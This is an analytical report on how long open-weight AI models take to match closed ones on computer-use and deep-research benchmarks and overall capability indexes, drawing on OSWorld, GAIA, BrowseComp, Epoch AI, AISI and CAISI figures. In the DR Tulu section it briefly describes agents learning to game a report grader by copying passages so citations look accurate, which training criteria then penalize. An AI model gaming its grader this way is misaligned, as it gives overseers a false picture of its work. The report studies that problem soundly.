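OpenCUA, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2025, was therefore the first open model to reach Operator's score. Its 32-billion-parameter version scored 34.8% on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps. It beat the rerun of Operator's model by three to four points, or 10 to 16 tasks, at each of 15, 50 and 100 steps. The lag behind Operator was 190 to 220 days.

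Using the published 38.1% means comparing scores from different versions of the test. OpenCUA-72B's 45.0%, recorded on October 1, then gives a gap of about 251 days. The rerun is a better basis because the same people tested both models, although the version of Operator's model they tested may have differed from the one OpenAI launched.

### A fixed score and a moving leader

Both of those lags end when an open model reaches a fixed score. Comparing each open release with the best closed model available that day gives a different result. The step limit in the table is 100 unless noted.

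| Open release | Date | Its score | Closed leader at the time | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B | January 21, 2025 | 24.6% (50 steps) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22.0% (50 steps) | Original |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | April 16, 2025 | 27.5% (limit not given) | The full UI-TARS-1.5, 42.5% | Original |
| OpenCUA-32B | August 2025 | 34.8% | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% (50 steps) | Verified |
| OpenCUA-72B | October 1, 2025 | 45.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | Verified |
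| Kimi K2.5 | January 31, 2026 | 63.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | Verified |

(The last two dates are those of the official tests, and the weights may have come out on a different day.)

UI-TARS led for two days, until Operator came out. OpenCUA-72B passed Claude Sonnet 4 just after Anthropic had replaced it with Sonnet 4.5, whose full name carries the date September 29. Kimi K2.5 caught Sonnet 4.5 after about 124 days, but its lead in the table is misleading because Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had no official score of its own, though it had reached 67.1% in December inside a scaffold from the software company UiPath.

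Open models can follow closed ones by only a few months and still never close the gap in scores. The best closed score on OSWorld-Verified rose about three points a month, from Operator's 31.3% to the 86.0% that Claude Fable 5 had reached by August 2026. At that rate, open models following exactly four months behind would match every closed score in four months but always trail the current best by about twelve points.

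The target score can also change after a model has matched it. In April 2026, Holo3-35B-A3B, from the startup H Company, scored 80.4% in the official tests, level with or slightly ahead of the 79.6% Anthropic had reported for Claude Mythos Preview. Steel.dev, which keeps a list of developers' own results, records that Anthropic later changed its test software and revised its figure to 85.4%, leaving Holo3 five points behind.

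### How much of OpenCUA can outsiders repeat?

Wang and colleagues built a program that runs in the background on an annotator's own computer and records the screen, mouse and keyboard. The public dataset, AgentNet, has 22,625 tasks in more than 140 applications and 190 websites, with an average of 18.6 steps per task.

A recording contains thousands of tiny mouse movements, so the team merged them into actions such as a click or a typed phrase. They matched each action with the last distinct screenshot from before the mouse started moving, because a screenshot from the moment of the click would give the answer away by showing the pointer already on the button.

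Training on these pairs alone gave a success rate of only 4.4% on OSWorld. The model did much better when each step also included written reasoning about what had just happened and what to do next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model, wrote this reasoning for AgentNet and flagged mistakes in the human annotators' actions.

The team released the recording tool, code and models along with the data, which makes OpenCUA the most complete open recipe among these projects. Outsiders can repeat the method, but not the exact training behind the published scores. The 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions were trained on 41,428 recordings, nearly twice as many as the public set contains, because Moonshot made some of them and released only 5,000 of those. The training mix also included general data from Moonshot's Kimi team, and the largest model was trained on 8,000 further attempts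 by a system built on OpenAI's o3. Most versions start from Alibaba's Qwen models, whose pretraining data is private.

Even the 7-billion-parameter version used 128 Nvidia A100 chips for eight days, or about 25,000 chip-hours. That is within reach of a well-funded laboratory, but probably not a typical university group.

### The leaders in 2026

As of August 7, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the models that work only through the screen, with 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified. Holo3-35B-A3B appears to be the strongest open-weight entry, at 80.4%, but the leaderboard doesn't show which models have public weights. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% and Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1%, and both developers usually publish their weights. The best open-weight score could therefore be anywhere from 73% to 80%. Alibaba has reported 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max, which is probably closed.

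All of these scores exceed the human baseline of 72.4%, but that baseline comes from the original test, and XLANG Lab did not measure people again after the repairs. With scores this close to the maximum, differences between leading models may soon reflect faulty tasks as much as ability.

The lab released a harder benchmark on June 26, 2026. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. An agent gets full credit only if it passes every checkpoint in a task. OpenAI and Meta have already used the benchmark for new models, so measuring later lags will probably require a different target and start date.

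### The lag under each test

The technique's lag is counted from Anthropic's beta. The last column counts from Operator instead and uses the official rerun for the score match.

| Test | Release | Lag from Anthropic's beta | Lag from Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional version | OSWorld's own agents | −204 to −175 days | −297 to −268 days |
| Open-weight version | CogAgent-9B | At most 91 days (3.0 months) | At most −2 days |
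| Score match, first published score | UI-TARS-72B for Anthropic, OpenCUA-32B for Operator | 91 days (3.0 months) | 190–220 days (6.3–7.2 months) |
| Score match, closed leader of the day | None that lasted | Two days level or ahead in January 2025 | Perhaps briefly level in April 2026 |
| Open recipe, with some data and the base models excluded | OpenCUA | 283–313 days (9.3–10.3 months) | 190–220 days (6.3–7.2 months) |

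## Deep-research agents: 24 hours or most of a year

On February 2, 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a cited report. Two days later, Hugging Face published an open version that a small team had built in about 24 hours, but it ran on one of OpenAI's models. Open-weight models took seven to nine months to match OpenAI's scores, depending on the benchmark. A public recipe for training a model to write such reports took about nine months.

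### Plan, search, revise, write

A chatbot with web search usually runs a query or two and then answers. A deep-research agent keeps deciding what to look for next. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* describes roughly this process:

1. The agent breaks the question into smaller tasks and shows the plan to the user, who can change it.
2. It runs searches and reads the pages it finds.
3. After each result it works out what is still missing or contradictory, and searches again.
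4. It drafts a report with links to its sources and criticizes and corrects the draft several times.

A scaffold can run this loop around an unmodified model. If a developer trains the model to search well, the scaffold can be quite simple.

According to *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a version of o3 to carry out long searches and to backtrack when one led nowhere. The training tasks ranged from questions with checkable answers to open-ended ones, which OpenAI graded against written criteria (*Deep research system card*, 2025). Open projects took most of 2025 to start training on open-ended tasks.

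### Google's launch and two older projects

Google had a product with the same name 53 days before OpenAI did. Citron (2024) announced it for paying subscribers on December 11, 2024, in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, so that is the introduction date. Most open projects still tried to reproduce OpenAI's version, probably because OpenAI published benchmark scores and Google's announcement had none. The lags below are measured from both dates.

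Open code for this kind of work is older than either product. GPT Researcher was doing agentic web searches in 2023, according to the newsletter article *Agents Go Deep*. STORM, which Stanford researchers published in early 2024, writes Wikipedia-style articles with citations. It has a model interview simulated experts, whose answers come from web searches. Both projects normally called closed models, which the functional test allows, so the lag for a functional version is negative by at least 346 days.

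News coverage in February 2025 somewhat obscured this. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* lists "assafelovic", the account behind GPT Researcher, among the developers who had made their own open versions of OpenAI's product.

### What Hugging Face built in 24 hours

Hugging Face tested its agent on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that have one short answer but take several steps and tools to work out. One question is which fruits in a 2008 painting were on the October 1949 breakfast menu of an ocean liner that later served as a film prop, so the agent has to recognize the fruits, identify the ship and find the menu. *GAIA* (2023) reports that people answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 answered 15% correctly using plugins that the researchers had picked by hand for each question.

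GAIA's answers are public for 165 validation questions and private for about 300 test questions. OpenAI reported 67.4% on the validation set, with 74% on the easiest of three levels and 48% on the hardest. It had found that the answers were widely leaked online, so it blocked several websites before testing.

Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) reports a score of 55.15%, or 91 of 165 questions, about 20 fewer than OpenAI's agent. The post doesn't name the model behind that score, but the team announced that the agent was "powered by o1." Error messages that visitors to the demo pasted under the post also came from OpenAI's API. The Decoder's statement that Hugging Face relied on open-source language models is therefore wrong.

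The project passes only the functional test. It relies on o1, which nobody outside OpenAI can download. Its score was 12 points below OpenAI's, and Hugging Face had no training recipe to publish because it hadn't trained a model.

The team's own contribution was a scaffold in which the model writes its actions as short programs. Most agents at the time wrote them in JSON, one request per step. Such an agent needs 20 requests to run four searches of five steps each, while a program can run them all in one action. When the team switched the same setup to JSON, its score fell to 33%.

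That 22-point drop probably overstates how much code helps in general, since the team had designed the rest of the setup around code. Magentic-One, the Microsoft agent from which Hugging Face took its text browser and file reader, had scored about 46% without this change.

The choice of model mattered at least as much. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran Hugging Face's scaffold on GAIA with other closed models. The scaffold scored 62.8% with GPT-5, 50.3% with GPT-4.1 and 37.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even with GPT-5, which came out six months after Deep Research, it didn't reach OpenAI's launch score.

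### Teaching open models to search

| Release | Date | What it was trained or built to produce | Days after OpenAI's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | March 2025 | Short answers | 27–57 |
| WebThinker | April 2025 | Short answers and reports | 58–87 |
| WebSailor, from Alibaba | July 2025 | Short answers to very obscure questions | 149–179 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, from Alibaba | September 2025 | Mainly short answers | 226–240 |
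| Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot | November 6, 2025 | General-purpose model with tools | 277 |
| DR Tulu, from the Allen Institute for AI and others | November 2025 | Reports | 272–301 |

*Search-R1* (2025) extended the training method of DeepSeek's R1-Zero to search. The model can pause its reasoning, write a query between two markers and continue once the scaffold has inserted the results. Two models trained this way did 41% and 20% better than the same models with ordinary retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to read. The code and data are public, so outsiders could repeat reinforcement learning for search within two months of OpenAI's launch of Deep Research. But the trained models answer factual questions in a few words and don't write reports.

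WebThinker, built on Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B, searches the live web and can draft a report as it goes. It met the open-weight test no more than 87 days after OpenAI's release. The true lag is probably shorter, since anyone could have connected an older scaffold to downloadable weights.

### How Alibaba trained Tongyi DeepResearch

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) starts from a Qwen3 base model with 30.5 billion weights, of which it uses 3.3 billion for each token. The training had four stages:

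1. In mid-training, the model went on predicting the next token, now on synthetic examples of plans, tool calls and decisions. The texts ran to 32,000 tokens at first and later to 128,000.
2. Supervised fine-tuning used complete searches carried out by strong open models. Alibaba filtered these strictly for quality.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model searched on its own and got a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise.
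4. Alibaba averaged the weights of several versions that had different strengths.

*Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the extra first stage. A general base model has seen few examples of an agent at work, so post-training has to teach it how agents behave and make it imitate expert demonstrations at the same time, and these aims can conflict.

Hard research questions are scarce, so Alibaba generated ones whose answers are easy to check. A program linked facts from the web into a graph, selected part of it, and made the details vaguer until the question was hard. One question describes an unnamed officer who governed a western territory and commanded a mounted regiment, then follows that regiment through eighty years of reorganizations. The answer is "12th Cavalry Regiment."

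Searching the real web thousands of times is slow and expensive, and a failed search can look like a mistake by the model. Alibaba therefore tested its methods on an offline copy of Wikipedia before training on the live web. It concluded that good data and a stable environment mattered more than the choice of algorithm. This may help explain why the published algorithms behind R1 did not produce a match within weeks.

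Tongyi DeepResearch scored 70.9% on GAIA, against OpenAI's 67.4%. This is a score match, but a weak one. The lead is about six questions, and the leaked answers had been online for seven more months. Alibaba also had another model judge the answers, whereas GAIA's protocol requires an exact match, according to *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025). In the same tests, GLM-4.5, an open-weight model from the summer of 2025, scored 66.0% in a plain search loop. If a match allowed a two-point shortfall, GLM-4.5 would have qualified, and the lag would have ended a month or more earlier.

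### BrowseComp, a harder test of searching

OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions, in April 2025. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), the question writers picked an answer and then chose facts that together fit only that answer. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s TV series with an actor born in Tennessee, another who was a Caribbean immigrant, and a third whose father worked in law enforcement for more than 30 years. The writers kept a question only if another person couldn't solve it within ten minutes and neither ChatGPT nor an early version of Deep Research could solve it.

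Allabadi and colleagues also show that passing the functional test guarantees little. They tried a different project, also called Open Deep Research, which writes one search query, opens the top result and answers from that page. It got none of 60 BrowseComp questions right, and systems from Anthropic and Google also got none right. After the researchers changed the open agent to split each question into parts and search repeatedly, it got six right.

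OpenAI's Deep Research scored 51.5% on the full benchmark. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 43.4%, about eight points short, although it had passed on GAIA. It reached 58.3% in Alibaba's Heavy Mode, where several agents research the same question in parallel and another model combines their findings. The extra agents mean that this score isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, but that may not matter to a user who only wants the answer.

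Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and reported a BrowseComp score of 60.2%, above Deep Research's 51.5%. K2 Thinking is a general-purpose model, not a search specialist, so part of the 277-day wait was for stronger open models. The 51.5% isn't quite a launch score, since BrowseComp appeared two months after Deep Research. The benchmark also used questions that an earlier version of Deep Research had failed, which, if anything, lowered the score that open models had to beat.

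### Grading the whole report

People use these agents to write reports, but neither GAIA nor BrowseComp evaluates reports. To write a good one, an agent has to select what matters, deal with sources that disagree, and attach each citation to a claim it supports. An agent could answer every question in both benchmarks correctly and still do these things badly.

DeepResearch Bench grades complete reports on general topics. A model compares each one with a reference report, and a score of 50 means the two are equally good. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, combine it with three other tests of long answers, on health, on research questions in many fields and on the scientific literature. These are the scores in the paper's 2026 conference version:

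| System | Weights | DeepResearch Bench | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | Closed | 50.7 | 65.8 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Closed | 48.8 | Not available |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Closed | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| DR Tulu, 8 billion weights | Open | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| WebThinker, report mode | Open | 40.6 | 50.2 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Open | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| Search-R1, 7 billion weights | Open | 9.5 | 14.9 |

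On DeepResearch Bench, Search-R1 scores far below an ordinary Qwen3 model of similar size that is simply given some search results, which gets 33.3. Qwen3 is newer, which may explain part of the gap, but Shao and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. Removing the long-answer examples from their fine-tuning data lowered scores on all the long-answer tests, while removing the short-answer examples barely changed those scores.

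The scaffold affects scores here too. WebThinker averages 28.9 in its normal mode and 50.2 in report mode, which uses the same weights but follows a fixed procedure for writing reports.

### Training on reports without a right answer

DR Tulu was the first fully open project to train a model directly on whole reports. Shao and colleagues began by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 16,000 searches and answers by GPT-5. They followed this with reinforcement learning, in which a second model graded each report against a weighted list of criteria:

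score = (w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + …) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here w is the weight of a criterion and J is the grader's verdict (0, 0.5 or 1). Suppose a report on a drug should mention a known liver risk (weight 3) and say how common it is (weight 2), and should not copy its sources word for word (weight −1). If a report mentions the risk, is vague about how common it is, and copies its sources word for word, it scores (3 + 1 − 1) / 5, or 0.6.

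Writing the criteria is hard because the grader may have less information about the topic than the agent does after an hour of searching. Shao and colleagues had a model search the web and write criteria from what it found. During training, the model also compared several reports on the same question and added criteria that rewarded useful facts found in one of the reports or penalized bad habits, such as copying passages to make the citations look accurate. The researchers dropped criteria on which all the reports scored the same, since the agent could learn nothing from them.

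These evolving criteria added at most two points to the average in the team's tests. Reinforcement learning as a whole added nearly twelve, from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the gain came from long training on graded reports. The final run took 27,000 chip-hours, or about $54,000 at $2 an hour. DR Tulu had copied GPT-5's searches, but it finished well ahead of GPT-5, which scored 51.3 with the same search tools.

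DR Tulu has a tiny lead over OpenAI's agent on the four-test average only because of the scientific literature test, where it scores 88.3 against 79.6. On the other three tests, it averages 58.0, two points below OpenAI's agent. The literature test also accounts for much of DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi DeepResearch, which doesn't write citations and so gets no credit for them. Without that test, DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.8.

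The team also worked with medical experts to write 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. GPT-5 and Gemini with search recovered more of the facts the experts wanted, but DR Tulu supported its claims about as well. Learning to write a well-sourced report is apparently easier for an 8-billion-weight model than learning to reach the right conclusion.

In this 2026 comparison, GPT-5 with search has the highest four-test average of the closed systems, and DR Tulu has the highest of the open ones. Their averages differ by 0.2 points, but their scores on DeepResearch Bench differ by 5.3. All the systems compared are built on models from 2025 or earlier. The comparison omits GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, any of which would probably change the order.

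### The lag under each test

DR Tulu's data, code and weights are public, but its base model's pretraining data is not. Tongyi DeepResearch fails the open-recipe test because Shao and colleagues mark neither its training code nor its data as public. Others have begun to fill that gap. *MidTool* (2026) builds an open collection of mid-training data for tool use, and *Glasseek* (2026) offers a transparent recipe for training search agents.

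| Test | Release | Lag from Google's launch | Lag from OpenAI's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional version | GPT Researcher | At most −346 days | At most −399 days |
| Functional version, built in response to OpenAI | Hugging Face's agent | 55 days (1.8 months) | 2 days |
| Open-weight version | WebThinker | At most 140 days (4.6 months) | At most 87 days (2.9 months) |
| Score match on GAIA | Tongyi DeepResearch | No launch score | At most 240 days (7.9 months) |
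| Score match on BrowseComp, one agent | Kimi K2 Thinking | No launch score | At most 277 days (9.1 months) |
| Open recipe, short answers only, base model excluded | Search-R1 | 80–110 days | 27–57 days |
| Open recipe, whole reports, base model excluded | DR Tulu | 325–354 days (10.7–11.6 months) | 272–301 days (8.9–9.9 months) |

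## Checking against how far whole open models trail

Several groups estimate how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. Most estimates for 2026 fall between two and ten months, and Mozilla and Epoch AI both give about four. These figures are a rough check on the lags for individual techniques.

This check compares how long open models took to match a technique's score with how far they trailed the frontier overall at the time of the match. If the match took much longer than the overall gap, something about the technique itself probably held outsiders back, such as missing training data. Open models took up to 7.9 months to match OpenAI's Deep Research on GAIA and up to 9.1 months on BrowseComp, in a period when they trailed by three or four months overall. That fits Alibaba's experience that hard research questions to train on were scarce.

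If open models reproduce a technique much faster than they catch up in general ability, the technique was easy to copy or the test was easy to pass. For example, NexusRaven-V2 matched GPT-4 at single function calls after 175 days, while open models needed well over a year to match GPT-4's general ability.

The check can't confirm the lag for reasoning, because both figures count the days from o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1. R1's lag as a reproduction of the technique is 130 days, and Raschka also puts R1 as a whole model 130 days behind.

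The two kinds of figure can also differ when both are correct. A scaffold can reproduce a technique without changing any model's score, and the target for reproducing a technique stays fixed while the frontier moves. Some whole-model estimates also count near misses as matches, which a strict score comparison would not.

### Epoch AI's daily comparison

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used the index to measure the gap on every day from January 1 to May 28:

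1. Find the open-weight model with the highest score available that day.
2. Look back through the closed models that have led the index, and find the last day on which the leader was not significantly better than that open model.
3. Count the days since then.

The average over the whole period was four months.

Epoch AI used bootstrap samples to decide whether a closed model was significantly better than an open one. It drew benchmark results at random from its full collection, allowing repeats, and recalculated every model's score from the new set. It did this many times to see how much the scores depend on which results happen to be in the collection. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples.

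That rule is generous. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 18, 2025, scores 153.5. If matching a model means scoring higher than it, Kimi K2.6 has matched GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so by these scores it was five months behind at release.

Suppose, using invented counts, that the open model beat Gemini 3 Pro in 200 of 1,000 samples and the December leaders in 150. It would then count as level with all of them, and the gap would be measured from the release of the first clearly better model. If that was Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, the gap would be about two and a half months.

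Over the whole period, requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag from four months to six. Six months is the fairer comparison for a technique's score match, which usually requires the open model to equal the original's score.

Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, and because companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. The true gap could also be smaller, because the comparison may have left out the best open model. DeepSeek V4 Pro had been out for a month by the end of May but still had no index score.

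### Three months, four months or a year

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported a gap of about three months, or more exactly 3.5, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The estimate covered January 2023 to October 2025 and averaged over score levels instead of days. For each level, Epoch AI measured the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one, again accepting statistical ties. The 2026 figure of four months is well inside that interval, so the two figures are poor evidence that open models have fallen further behind.

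According to TIME, Epoch AI's 2024 report found a much longer gap, with open models about a year behind closed ones and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B taking about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. But Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind at its release, and Epoch AI's later index rates it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed model at the time.

Part of the disagreement arises because the two figures compare Llama 3.1 with different closed models. The 16 months run from the release of GPT-4 to the release of Llama 3.1. Raschka's 71 days start on May 13, 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the first closed model to match Llama 3.1's score on his index.

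GPT-4's long lead also made lag figures from that period sensitive to small differences in score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. In January 2024, an open model that scored just below GPT-4 was ten months behind, while one that scored just above it would have been in the lead. With leads as short as seven weeks, the same difference in score typically changes the lag by only about that much.

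### Lag at release and lag today

Raschka measures each major open model on the day its weights became public, using an Artificial Analysis index built for comparisons over time. (The firm's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions.)

| Open model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
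| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

With Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot took 64 days to catch up with a given level of ability. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so the level available to somebody who had to use an open model was by then 93 days old.

Because the gap grows daily, release lags of two or three months can produce an average gap of four. Kimi K3's lag was 95 days when its weights came out on July 27. If no open model overtook it before K3.1 Pro, the gap grew to 194 days by November 3, dropped to 64 the next day when K3.1 Pro came out, and rose to 93 by December 3. The average gap over those 130 days is 129 days, or 4.2 months.

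The gap also depends on which open models a user will accept. Amazon's Ergo was the leading American open model on December 3, and Claude Fable 5 had reached its level 177 days earlier. A company that avoided Chinese models was therefore about six months behind the frontier, twice as far as one that could use Kimi.

### Counting one threshold at a time

A May 2026 analysis examined 17 benchmarks separately rather than combining them into an index. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points. For each threshold, the researchers measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so.

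Suppose a closed model scores 52% in March, one open model scores 43% in June, and another scores 53% in September. The 40% threshold gives a gap of three months, and the 50% threshold gives six. The 45% threshold involves the same two models as the 50% one, so it adds no new gap. The researchers dated each gap to the open model's release, so the result is backward-looking. They calculated about 110 gaps.

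Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. In both groups, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

The method assumes that every important model has been tested on each benchmark, which is rarely true. If the first open model to cross a threshold was never tested, the method uses a later one and overestimates the gap. The researchers therefore rejected thresholds where a missing model would probably have changed the result. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgments, and the researchers overruled some of them, always to include a data point.

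Hosting faults also make the gap look larger, especially on private benchmarks. People who run private tests often use outside companies that host the open model and promise to keep no data, because sending the questions to the model's developer would risk a leak. Some of these hosts run the model with subtle faults that lower its score.

Lucky scores also bias the comparison in favor of closed models. If four closed models and one open model all have a true ability of 48% on a test, with random errors of about three points, the best closed model will score about 51% on average and cross the 50% threshold, while the open model will usually miss it. Benchmarks tend to include more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to cross early.

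Some of the older scores came from the developers themselves, and several of the "private" tests are only partly private. OpenAI has had access to some of the FrontierMath math benchmark, and closed models have received questions from the ARC-AGI puzzle tests through their developers' interfaces. If this raised closed models' scores, it would make the gap between open and closed models look larger than it is.

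Estimates for single skills also differ. Open models trailed by about 7 months at checking furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the gap in cyber skills at 4 to 7 months. Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months in October.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro under every method

DeepSeek released the weights of V4 Pro on April 24, 2026. The model was about two months or about eight months behind the frontier, depending on who measured it.

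| Who measured it | What the tests cover | Nearest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks of its own choice | Just short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3–6 months |
| AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated cyberattacks | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than about 7 months |
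| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | No score by the end of May | Unknown |

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the shortest figure, using the same basic method as Raschka but a different index. It identifies Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on February 17, as the earliest closed model to score at least as high as V4 Pro.

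The measured lag depends heavily on how the index ranks the closed models. On Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3 Pro scores slightly higher than Sonnet 4.6, although it came out three months earlier. If V4 Pro had scored the same as Sonnet 4.6 on that index, its lag would have been counted from Gemini 3 Pro and would have been about 5.2 months instead of 2.2.

The older model DeepSeek V3 shows how large this effect can be. yaroslavvb's index matches it with Claude 3 Opus, a lag of 9.8 months, the longest on that list. Cloutier and colleagues, who average four benchmarks, put it roughly level with GPT-4o, which was then seven and a half months old. Epoch AI's October 2025 scores place it above every closed model released before o1-mini, which came out 105 days before DeepSeek V3.

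*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) concludes that the model trails the frontier by three to six months, even though it reports scores marginally below those of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were about two months old. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, the model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only approached Opus 4.5, which was five months old.

AISI tested only cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5. The longer tests simulate company networks. One network takes 32 steps to break into completely, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro got less far there than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the leader in cyber skills. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than narrow tasks. Still, DeepSeek's agent tests and AISI's tests both suggest that V4 Pro falls further behind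 as tasks get longer.

The threshold analysis didn't include a V4 Pro score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. V4 Pro scored 46% in the US government's evaluation, published on May 1, but the researchers were reluctant to use that score because the government had run the test differently from the test's official organizers. With that score, V4 Pro would be matched with several closed models from November 2025, a gap of five months. At lower thresholds, the match might be Grok 4, from July 2025, a gap of more than nine months. The lag measured for one model on a single benchmark can therefore vary widely with the threshold.

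### How CAISI got eight months

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the same function that turns a difference in rewards into a probability in chat training. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties at once, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro gets 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gets 999 and GPT-5.5 gets 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

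These are the scores behind the comparison:

| Test | Are the questions public? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Partly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
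| FrontierScience | Yes | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Average of three mathematics contests | Yes | 96% | 94% | 98% |

V4 Pro is about level with Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics, but trails by 14 to 17 points on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. These three tests count heavily because CAISI gives each of its five fields the same weight, then splits it equally among the benchmarks in that field. If only the tests in the table counted, the hacking puzzles and ARC-AGI-2 would each have a fifth of the weight and PortBench a tenth. Together they would make up half the result, while the three mathematics contests would share a fifth.

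CAISI also compares countries rather than open and closed models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, so CAISI's eight-month gap is less unusual than it looks next to the four-month gap for open models. The difference between the two kinds of comparison matters less in 2026 than it used to, because the strongest open models are Chinese.

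### Can outsiders trust a test they can't see?

Outsiders can't fully inspect two of the three tests that hurt V4 Pro most. Nobody outside CAISI can check whether PortBench's tasks are fair or whether its grading scripts reject correct answers. This is a serious objection, since even OSWorld, which is public, had hundreds of reported problems, and its maintainers could repair them partly because outside users had found them. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, but its July report on another model gave only a short paragraph. CAISI is also an American government office that was comparing a Chinese model with American ones, so critics have reason to want evidence they can check.

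CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made V4 Pro look bad. It ran the downloaded weights on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, which makes faulty hosting an unlikely explanation for the result. These precautions rule out some of the simpler ways the result could be wrong, but they don't prove that PortBench is a good test.

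The argument for keeping test questions secret is that developers can't train on questions they have never seen. CAISI notes that DeepSeek's self-reported scores put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, while CAISI's own tests matched it with the older GPT-5. Z.ai placed the coding ability of GLM-5.2, its June 2026 model, between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives it 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and finds it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

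GLM-5.2 also allows a check on CAISI itself. In cyber skills, CAISI matched it with Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. AISI used different tests and found the same match on its narrow tasks. This supports CAISI's general approach, though not PortBench in particular, because the cyber benchmarks it used are public. (CAISI's overall match for GLM-5.2 was GPT-5.2, about six months older. That suite no longer included ARC-AGI-2, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with V4 Pro's eight months.)

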